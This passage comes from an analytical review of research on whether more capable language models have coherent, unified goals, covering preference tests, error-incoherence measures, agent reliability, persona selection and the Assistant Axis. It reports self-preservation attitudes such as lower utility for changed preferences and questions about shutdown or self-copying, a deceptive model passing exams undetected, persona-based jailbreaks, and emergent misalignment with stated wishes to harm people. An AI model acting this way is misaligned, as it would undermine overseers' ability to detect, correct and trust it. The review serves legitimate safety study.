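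Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and they connect this pattern with moral disagreement in the training text. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion and three concern personal freedom, so a few problematic statements could produce the same result.

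Nano, Mini and Standard are three sizes from one generation, so comparing their scores can't show whether GPT-5.4 is more coherent than GPT-4 or GPT-5. No other family in the experiment has more than one generation either. The ladder test gives good reason to doubt that coherence grows automatically with size, but it doesn't show whether successive frontier models are becoming more coherent.

Larger models might have more consistent preferences for reasons other than their size. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that developers now train for consistency directly, for example by teaching a model to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. They expect this to make models more coherent. If they are right, preferences will become more coherent from one release to the next because of this training, and the increase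 won't be evidence that general intelligence leads to a single set of aims.

### Choices between tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they had chosen. A hypothetical choice, such as one about receiving a kayak, means little to a language model, and nothing happens after the model makes it. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and ranked them by a composite index of benchmark scores instead of MMLU, on which many of the models already scored near the top. The choices covered Quora questions, professional tasks from 44 occupations, and shorter or longer versions of one exercise.

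As Mazeika and colleagues had found, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices and stronger preferences. This replication is valuable because the tasks, most of the models and the measure of capability were new. It is also the best available evidence that the trend continued into 2026. But the 20 models again differ in size, age, developer and training all at once, and only some use reasoning mode.

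Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several models. They removed these from their measure of preference strength by estimating the effect of the first position separately. The same bias can distort counts of cycles. If a model always chooses the first option and the order is random, each choice is effectively a coin flip, and a quarter of its triples will be cycles. A decline in cycles could therefore come from a decline in position bias.

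One of their results is harder to explain by competence, and it concerns what models choose, not just how reliably they choose it. Models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, such as sorting 40 or 80 words alphabetically, or writing 40 or 80 crossword clues. At the same length of output, they chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. A more capable model should find the long list easier, and more capable models also write more when they are free to write anything. The finding is a little fragile, since the correlation drops to 0.49 (p = 0.05) without Google's Gemini models. Models may also have learned that long lists bring more mistakes, in which case they are avoiding errors rather than boredom.

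Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower, so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. Developers presumably didn't intend this. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in the training objectives. If so, the models hadn't simply memorised those preferences as instructions, but the preferences could still be stable without belonging to one system of aims. A dislike of alphabetising and a dislike of awkward truths, for example, could be unrelated habits.

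### Wording and indifference

If a ranking belongs to the model, it should survive a change in wording. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same choices in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of letters, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, so these two models' rankings are unlikely to be artifacts of one prompt. But the check covered only two models, so it doesn't show whether robustness to wording grows with capability. A high correlation across hundreds of outcomes can also hide many small reversals between closely ranked outcomes, which the ladder test detects.

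Mazeika, Ajayi and Wang all used forced choices, and none of them let the model reply that it had no preference. This matters because Mazeika and colleagues also require coherent preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the model either prefers one or is indifferent. A person may be unable to compare a career in music with one in medicine. This differs from indifference, because a slightly higher salary in one of them wouldn't settle the matter. A forced choice produces an answer even when the respondent can't compare the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat firmer answers as a sign of completeness, but someone who has to name a letter can be firm about a comparison they would rather have declined to make. Testing old and new models with a third option would show whether more capable models really compare more outcomes or only comply better with the demand for a letter.

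Asking for numbers tests consistency more strictly than asking for choices. If someone would pay $30 for headphones and $20 for a book, they should need $10 to accept the book in place of the headphones. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for such estimates of a person's preferences and found that no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. Because the models were judging what somebody else wanted, the result concerns their skill at interpreting people rather than their own aims. But it is a reason to be cautious about utilities fitted to choices between A and B, since a model can rank options consistently without being consistent about how much more one is worth than another.

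### Whether stated preferences guide actions

Even a perfectly coherent ranking of outcomes is not evidence of agency if it has no effect on what the model does. Whether rankings affect behavior matters in practice because some of them are disturbing. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answers may contradict this when it is asked directly. They also found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had changed. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

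In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) made an early comparison of models' principles and choices. They asked a model about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then described a concrete situation, such as a runaway trolley that the model controls. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is just as hypothetical as the principle, since the model had no reason to think it was facing a real decision. The comparison can show that a model's judgments change with context, which is a failure of unity, but it doesn't test the model's actions.

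*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) came closer by testing whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. It first repeated Mazeika's procedure on seven recent models, with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or religion. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The figure for the smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, was 93.6%, which leaves larger models little room to do better on outcomes of this sort.

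Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told the model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better when a preferred outcome was at stake.

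Models did not write measurably better for outcomes they preferred. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did using reasoning mode for the essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

The null result would mean little if nothing could change the quality of the writing, so Zhou and Ackerman tried other cues. When they added a plea to do well because the competition mattered, the piece won 76.8% of the time. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", it won 61.2% of the time. When success would fund something generally harmful, the piece won only 40.5% of the time against one with no sponsor. The quality of the models' writing could evidently vary, and the judges could detect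 the difference.

Disbelief in the sponsor probably doesn't explain this result, because the harmful causes were equally fictional and the models still wrote worse for them. More plausibly, post-training has taught models to do good work for any acceptable client and to hold back when the purpose is harmful. A conscientious translator who prefers cats to dogs would likewise translate equally well for a cat charity and a dog charity. If so, the models may have a fairly unified policy that the utilities fitted to their forced choices don't describe.

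Preferences do seem to influence some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and others (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals lined up with their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, the largest models usually named their highest-utility option in free text. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 forced choices so that its answers would match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of its free answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. We would expect a larger fall if free answers came from an entirely separate habit, though that depends on how much the training changed the utilities of the options in those questions.

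All of these behaviours are forms of choosing or recommending. A ranking that carries over from naming a letter to naming a painting or a charity is broader than a habit tied to one prompt, but much narrower than a set of aims that determines how hard the model works and what it works towards. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of the cost, and the seven models they tested aren't successive generations. So there is evidence that more capable models make more consistent choices, but nobody has yet measured whether newer models act on their preferences more than older ones did.

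## Whether more capable models make more consistent errors

We can study a model's mistakes as well as what it says it would choose. In the classic story of a dangerous AI system, the system consistently fails in one direction because it pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. A system without steady aims would fail differently from one attempt to the next. If more capable models are becoming more unified, we might expect their remaining mistakes to become more consistent across attempts.

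In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed roughly the opposite in his "hot mess" theory of intelligence: the more intelligent an agent is, the less well a single goal explains its behaviour. His main example was people, who are cleverer than any other animal but still change their objectives and sabotage their own plans.

### Judging coherence by impression

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the theory with a survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) restates the design. Four volunteers each listed entities from a different category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and organisations such as companies and governments. Five volunteers then sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. None of the volunteers knew the hypothesis. Those sorting by coherence were asked how well a single fixed utility function would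 explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from undermining itself.

One group judged how intelligent various living creatures, organisations and AI models were, and another group judged how coherent they were. In all three categories, those judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

This is weak evidence. The volunteers were researchers whom Sohl-Dickstein knew, and although they largely agreed about intelligence, they often disagreed about coherence. They may have been answering different questions, because each had to combine separate traits into one ranking. The first part of the question counts against someone with many aims, such as a woman who runs a bakery, raises two children and sings in a choir, even if those aims don't conflict. The third part counts against someone who defeats his own aim,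 such as a man who joins a gym every January and cancels every February.

People may also judge an entity coherent when they understand everything it does. A sea anemone does little, all of it with an obvious purpose, while a crow does many things whose purpose we can't see. These would look incoherent even if the crow had good reasons for them. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility and called the survey a pilot. He also pointed out that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. An agent with 10 units of ability that applies 90% of them to its goal uses 9, while an agent with 100 units that wastes half of them still uses 50.

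### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Then

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

It runs from 0, for a mistake that never varies, to 1, for error that is all variation.

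Because error incoherence is a ratio, it can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. Suppose the right answer is 100. An older model's answers average 97, with a variance of 3. Its squared bias is 9, so its total error is 12 and its error incoherence is 3/12, or 0.25. A newer model's answers average 99, with a variance of 1. Its squared bias is 1, so its total error is 2 and its error incoherence is 1/2, or 0.5. The newer model's answers are more accurate on average and more consistent, but its error incoherence has doubled because its squared bias fell by a larger factor than its variance.

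Answers to a multiple-choice exam have no ordinary average, so Hägele and colleagues used a version for probabilities. Let y put all the probability on the right option, and let f be the probabilities a model gives in one attempt. The average error over many attempts is

E[−log f(right option)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)],

where D measures how far one distribution is from another, as in the formula for the perfect predictor, and f̄ is a kind of average of the attempts (their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1). The first term takes the place of squared bias and the second is the variance. For a whole exam, they divided the summed variance by the summed error.

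In statistics textbooks, variance usually comes from retraining a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it each question at least 30 times. On the exams, they put ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and collected three answers for each set, so a model that is easily swayed by the samples also gets a higher variance.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from MMLU and from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They also tried to fix real software in 500 tasks from SWE-bench, where automatic tests check each fix, and answered questions about their attitude to matters such as being shut down.

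### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering, divided them into groups of equal size, and calculated error incoherence for each group. For every model, error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. They call this their most robust finding. In the software tasks, o3-mini's error incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones got more answers right.

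Models write more about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The same was true of software tasks that took more actions.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. One critic suggested in an online forum that a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the four options, whereas a long one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then have more varied answers because of how the question is built, whichever model answered it. Another explanation is that some attempts are long because they have already gone wrong,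 just as people who lose their place in a long division take more time and make more varied mistakes.

One of the paper's own experiments fits the second explanation. When Hägele and colleagues allowed the models more reasoning, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made the answers erratic, allowing more reasoning should have increased error incoherence. They suggest that the larger allowance gives models more chances to backtrack and correct themselves. They say they did not investigate why error incoherence rises with length, so the critic's explanation remains open.

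Averaging several attempts reduced error incoherence much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias didn't change. If squared bias and variance both start at 4, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 1 and the error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging is practical for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

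### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, measuring each question's difficulty by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about it. As models grew, error incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though they describe the rise as noisy. They found a similar pattern on GPQA and in the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

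They explain the pattern by how fast each part of the error shrinks. Bias fell at a similar rate for every level of difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. For example, if each doubling of a model's size halved its squared bias and cut its variance by a fifth, a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2 would both fall to about 1 after three doublings. Total error would drop from 10 to about 2, while error incoherence would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5. If those rates continued, almost all the error of a very large model would be variance. But on real exam questions, the evidence for the difference in rates is the noisy trend, in models that are small by current standards.

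There are also reasons to doubt that the trend is evidence about consistency. The second half of the argument in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) is a re-analysis of the original answers.

 

For the open families, each attempt was a single letter, which the scoring converts into a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the zeros become a tiny number, 10⁻¹². Its logarithm is about −27.6, which is so large that the average f̄ ends up almost entirely on the model's most common answer. For a single question the result is approximately

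error incoherence ≈ (1 − share of most common answer) / (1 − share of right answer).

Two models can each give their most common answer eight times out of nine and still get different scores. If that answer is correct, the share of correct answers equals the share of the most common answer, so the score is 1, the maximum. If that answer is wrong and the remaining one is correct, the score is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

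The same thing happens over a whole exam of 100 questions, with ten attempts at each. A small model gets 40 questions wrong every time and the other 60 right eight times out of ten. It misses the right answer 520 times and departs from its usual answer 120 times, so its error incoherence is 120/520, or 0.23. A large model gets only 5 questions wrong every time and the other 95 right nine times out of ten. It misses 145 times and departs 95 times, so its error incoherence is 0.66. The large model changes its answer less often, but its error incoherence is almost three times as high because it gets far fewer questions wrong every time.

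Graham and colleagues then scored the original data in four other ways: how spread out a model's answers are, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and they also fell on GPQA. By these measures, larger models answer more consistently.

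A related problem with the software tasks is that, under Hägele and colleagues' formula, error incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. If a model's repairs pass a test with frequency p, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p.

Mistakes in the answer key may also affect the results on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that every key is correct. If a key lists C when the answer is B, a model that always answers B looks consistently wrong. Larger models make fewer slips on easy questions, so faulty keys could account for a larger share of their remaining error, which would lower error incoherence.

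None of this explains why errors were more incoherent on the questions models reasoned about longest. Models were also less accurate on those questions, and lower accuracy should normally reduce error incoherence. Hägele and colleagues also asked the frontier models for a probability for each option instead of a letter, and got similar results.

### Small networks trained to optimise

Exam questions involve many skills at once, so Hägele and colleagues also built a simple case in which they knew the goal. They wrote a program that walks downhill on the surface

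f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times steeper in one direction than in another, which makes it awkward to descend. The program took steps of a fixed length, and the researchers recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to read a position as a string of digits and write out the program's next step. Finally, they let each network walk by itself for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

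Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error incoherence rose with size. It also rose during a walk, though in the smaller networks it levelled off once they lost the path and got stuck. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is the paper's clearest result about size, but it is only loosely connected to unity. The networks always wrote the most probable digit, so two walks from the same point would be identical. The variance comes from using different starting points and does not measure whether a network behaves differently when it repeats a task. A forum critic also objected that a small network misses the bottom because it calculates badly, and that this kind of bias has nothing to do with pursuing a wrong goal. The objection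 is sound because the training data contained only one target. The experiment can show how accurately networks imitate the pursuit of a goal, but it gave them little chance to acquire a different one.

### Whether the term fits

The longest forum critique concerned the word "incoherence", which in everyday use describes an agent that can't pursue a plan. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence above 0.99, even though it hardly ever fails. The critic saw no reason to expect such a model to be harmless, and thought the paper and the blog post about it used the technical result to support claims about everyday incoherence.

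Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They revised the summary to report "an inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence", but the revised paper describes larger models as "sometimes" more incoherent in one heading and "often" more incoherent in the overview beneath it.

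A researcher defended the work, replying that developers try hard to reduce total error but make no comparable effort to change how it divides into bias and variance, so the division could well persist in stronger models. If it does, a powerful model that departs from its intended goal would be less likely to depart in the same way in every copy and at every moment. This would matter for safety even if departures were rare, because many copies that fail in different ways are easier to contain than many that fail in the same way. The reasoning is good, but it holds only if exam results carry over to cases where a model has goals of its own.

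The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state of its text leads to the next, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. The critic replied that almost none produce grammatical English either, but language models do because developers train them to. The researcher agreed, and said the point was only that every such property takes effort to produce. Developers are now making that effort by rewarding models for completing long tasks, so the argument gives little guidance about how coherent the resulting models will be.

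### What a wrong answer can show about aims

A student who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" on every test that asks. Her error incoherence is 0, the score that Hägele and colleagues associate with steady pursuit of the wrong goal, but her errors come from a false belief. Another student narrows a question down to two options and guesses. His answers vary from test to test, although his aim is always to pass. On exam questions, the consistency of errors is therefore poor evidence of whether there is a hidden aim.

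Variation can even be part of a plan. A good footballer shoots some penalties to the left and some to the right so that the goalkeeper can't predict the shot.

A model that behaved well to avoid suspicion would be even harder to detect this way. The researcher argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would reliably bring about an outcome nobody had asked for. That is true once the model acts. Until then, it would give the right answers on exams apart from a few ordinary slips that vary between attempts, so its error incoherence would be high.

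So the exam results are very weak evidence for or against unity of aims. Errors would be more informative on tasks we know a model can do. If a model reliably found a certain kind of bug in code written by people but kept missing it in code written by other copies of itself, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could first check that a model succeeds when nothing depends on the outcome, then see whether its failures in other conditions are biased in the same direction.

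Questions about the model itself come closer to this, since ignorance explains less of the variation in the answers. In one example from Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4 gave 30 answers to a question about being disconnected and switched between the two options on almost every attempt. A model with a firm wish to keep running, and no reason to hide it, wouldn't do that. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. A model could also switch because it had no preference or because the question had two reasonable readings.

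### Newer models

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025 or earlier. Research on later models has used other measures of consistency, most of which involve agents repeating a task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a trend. It tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its overall reliability score combines consistency with whether an agent copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, and whether its stated confidence matches its success. It measures the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

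An agent's consistency score therefore falls from 1 to 0 as it goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, and returns to 1 if it learns to complete the task every time. Any model will look least consistent on tasks that it completes about half the time. As models improve, those tasks will be harder ones, so a test that keeps adding harder tasks could find the same amount of inconsistency in every generation.

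In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the differences between contemporary models are large.

This 2026 paper reports repeated runs of 50 tasks. The share of tasks whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. These shares are hard to compare because the models had originally passed different numbers of the tasks. GPT-Sol and Sonnet also come from different companies, so the gap between them can't show how consistency changes from one generation to the next.

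Agents can also be consistently wrong, including on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted how many different sequences of actions four models used when they repeated a question. The models were right 82–87% of the time when they used one or two sequences, and 41–65% of the time when they used four or more, so consistency was usually a sign of competence. On the 36 hardest questions, however, models kept to one or two sequences in 61 cases, and in 52 of them the answer was scored as wrong. Some of these 52 were problems with the scoring, but the paper attributes about 70% of them to a model that had really settled on a wrong answer.

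Models also differ in whether their inconsistencies persist when a question is reworded. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability estimates fit together. For example, if there is a 40% chance of a strike, and a train has a 90% chance of being late during a strike and a 20% chance otherwise, its overall chance of being late must be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. GLM's departures from this rule scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove most of them. DeepSeek had persistent errors even when the question supplied every number, while Gemini's persistent errors were mostly in questions that didn't supply them all. Within every model, estimates that broke the rule by more were also further from the truth, so here too the measure of coherence partly measures accuracy.

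Graham and colleagues tried to remove the innocent explanations for varying answers. They wrote 175 questions that were short, had one natural reading, and concerned either something important or something with a clear answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups only if nobody could sincerely hold both. The score is the entropy of the groups,

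H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and about 0.20 if one answer contradicts the other 19.

Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The average score was 0.06, about what a model would get if it contradicted itself once in 20 attempts on three questions out of ten. Each model held a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Sonnet 4, the model that kept switching its answer about being disconnected, was one of the 16. Some of the inconsistency in earlier tests may therefore have come from unclear or unimportant questions. But because older and newer models all scored close to 0, the test can show little of any trend, and they don't claim that it proves frontier models are coherent.

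The same test gave very different results for versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on one narrow kind of text. A version trained to write insecure code scored 0.89. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. The insecure-code version was also worse at school mathematics than the original, so lost ability might explain some of its contradictions. But a version trained on harmless-looking details that together match Hitler's biography was as good at mathematics as the original and still contradicted itself far more often. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

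The version trained on the biographical details is better evidence about unity than the exam scores, because its consistency changed while its ability, at least in mathematics, did not. Graham and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Models trained on equal numbers of politically slanted economics answers and ordinary examples were as consistent as the original. How often a model contradicts itself therefore depends on the mixture of text in its later training as well as on its capability.

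## Whether training gives a model one stable character

The original GPT-4.1 seems to have had one stable character, but training on insecure code was enough to make its character inconsistent. Whether a stable character makes a model more unified depends on how much of the model's behaviour it governs and how easily another character can replace it.

### One character among many

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, and Shanahan and others took a similar view in 2023. Ajayi and colleagues, who found many small inconsistencies in models' choices with their ladder test, summarise the idea by describing a model as a superposition of billions of possible characters with no stable identity. Each piece of text narrows the range of characters. For example, a prompt that opens like a sea captain's log rules out most of them, and the model continues as one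 of those that remain. Drexler's impression that the base version of GPT-4 drifted between personas fits this view.

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to finished assistants. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network to enact many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original, and they name janus and Shanahan among their forerunners.

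Some of the evidence that the network built the Assistant out of human characters comes from odd slips. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. It is hard to see why a developer would train a model to say these things. Marks and colleagues also cite research that compared models before and after post-training and found that under 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the finished model.

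Whether a model writes as the Assistant depends partly on the format of the text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, and wrote no poem. But some traits persist outside the Assistant's replies. When the text was a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. It also favored coin-flip results that led to tasks it preferred, even when it was writing the user's part. A pure simulator would not be expected to do either, so post-training seems to have given these models some traits that apply to more than one character.

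Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network behind the Assistant is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals, an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, or something in between. One intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. A user would see the same denials either way, so steady behaviour in conversation can't show that a single character produces it.

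### Finding the Assistant inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

The researchers started with 275 roles, including a lawyer, a jester, a ghost and a hive, and wrote five prompts for each role to get a model to play it. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's activations over the answers that did. This gave each role a vector, which is a long list of numbers, or two vectors if the model played the role fully in some answers and kept mentioning that it was an AI in others.

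They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, depending on the model. The direction with the most variation was almost the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. When the models answered as the default Assistant, their activations were very close to the consultants' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, they were 0.03 from that end, but at least 0.27 from either end in the other leading directions.

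The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction:

v = (average activations of the default Assistant) − (average activations of the fully played roles).

Lu and colleagues measure how Assistant-like the model is at a given moment by taking the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ of its activations h with the direction v. They call this the projection, and a higher value means the model is more Assistant-like.

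To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations along it while the model was answering. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose when pushed far enough.

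The axis also comes partly from pre-training. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same leading directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B as in the finished model. However, they measured them while the base model processed answers written by the finished model, so the result shows that the base model can distinguish the characters, not that it would produce them itself. They got better evidence by steering two base models towards the Assistant and having them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The steered models described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious purposes less often. This supports the claim that post-training selects from characters the network learned in pre-training.

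### Conversations that move a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models through conversations with users simulated by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever model simulated the user.

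Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but their analysis suggests that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on a gradual slide. The content of that message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen an information broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen moved back towards the Assistant only after the user asked a series of practical questions. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the attempts, though it had complied with the earlier unethical requests.

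Distance from the Assistant also predicts harmful behaviour to some extent. The researchers created 2,750 openings by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each one with 440 harmful requests. The further a model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it complied with the harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The correlation is only moderate because the axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, and carries less information about which character has replaced it. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

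To keep models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest projection they allow, each activation changes according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. They set τ near the usual value for the Assistant and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

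They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. These jailbreaks gave the model a persona likely to comply. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same requests without a persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a separate conversation without capping, Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

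This is good evidence that much of a model's good conduct depends on its being in one particular character. But an attack that works 80% of the time would still work about a third of the time after a 60% cut, so the axis can't account for all of the harm. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new attacks.

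The experiment can't show whether models' characters are becoming steadier over time. The three models come from three developers, differ in size and training, and include no frontier models. None used reasoning mode. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant, but their evidence covers only these three models.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

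If one character governs much of what a model does, changing the character in one area should change behaviour in others. In 2025 Betley and others found an example, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

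*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how far the change had spread.

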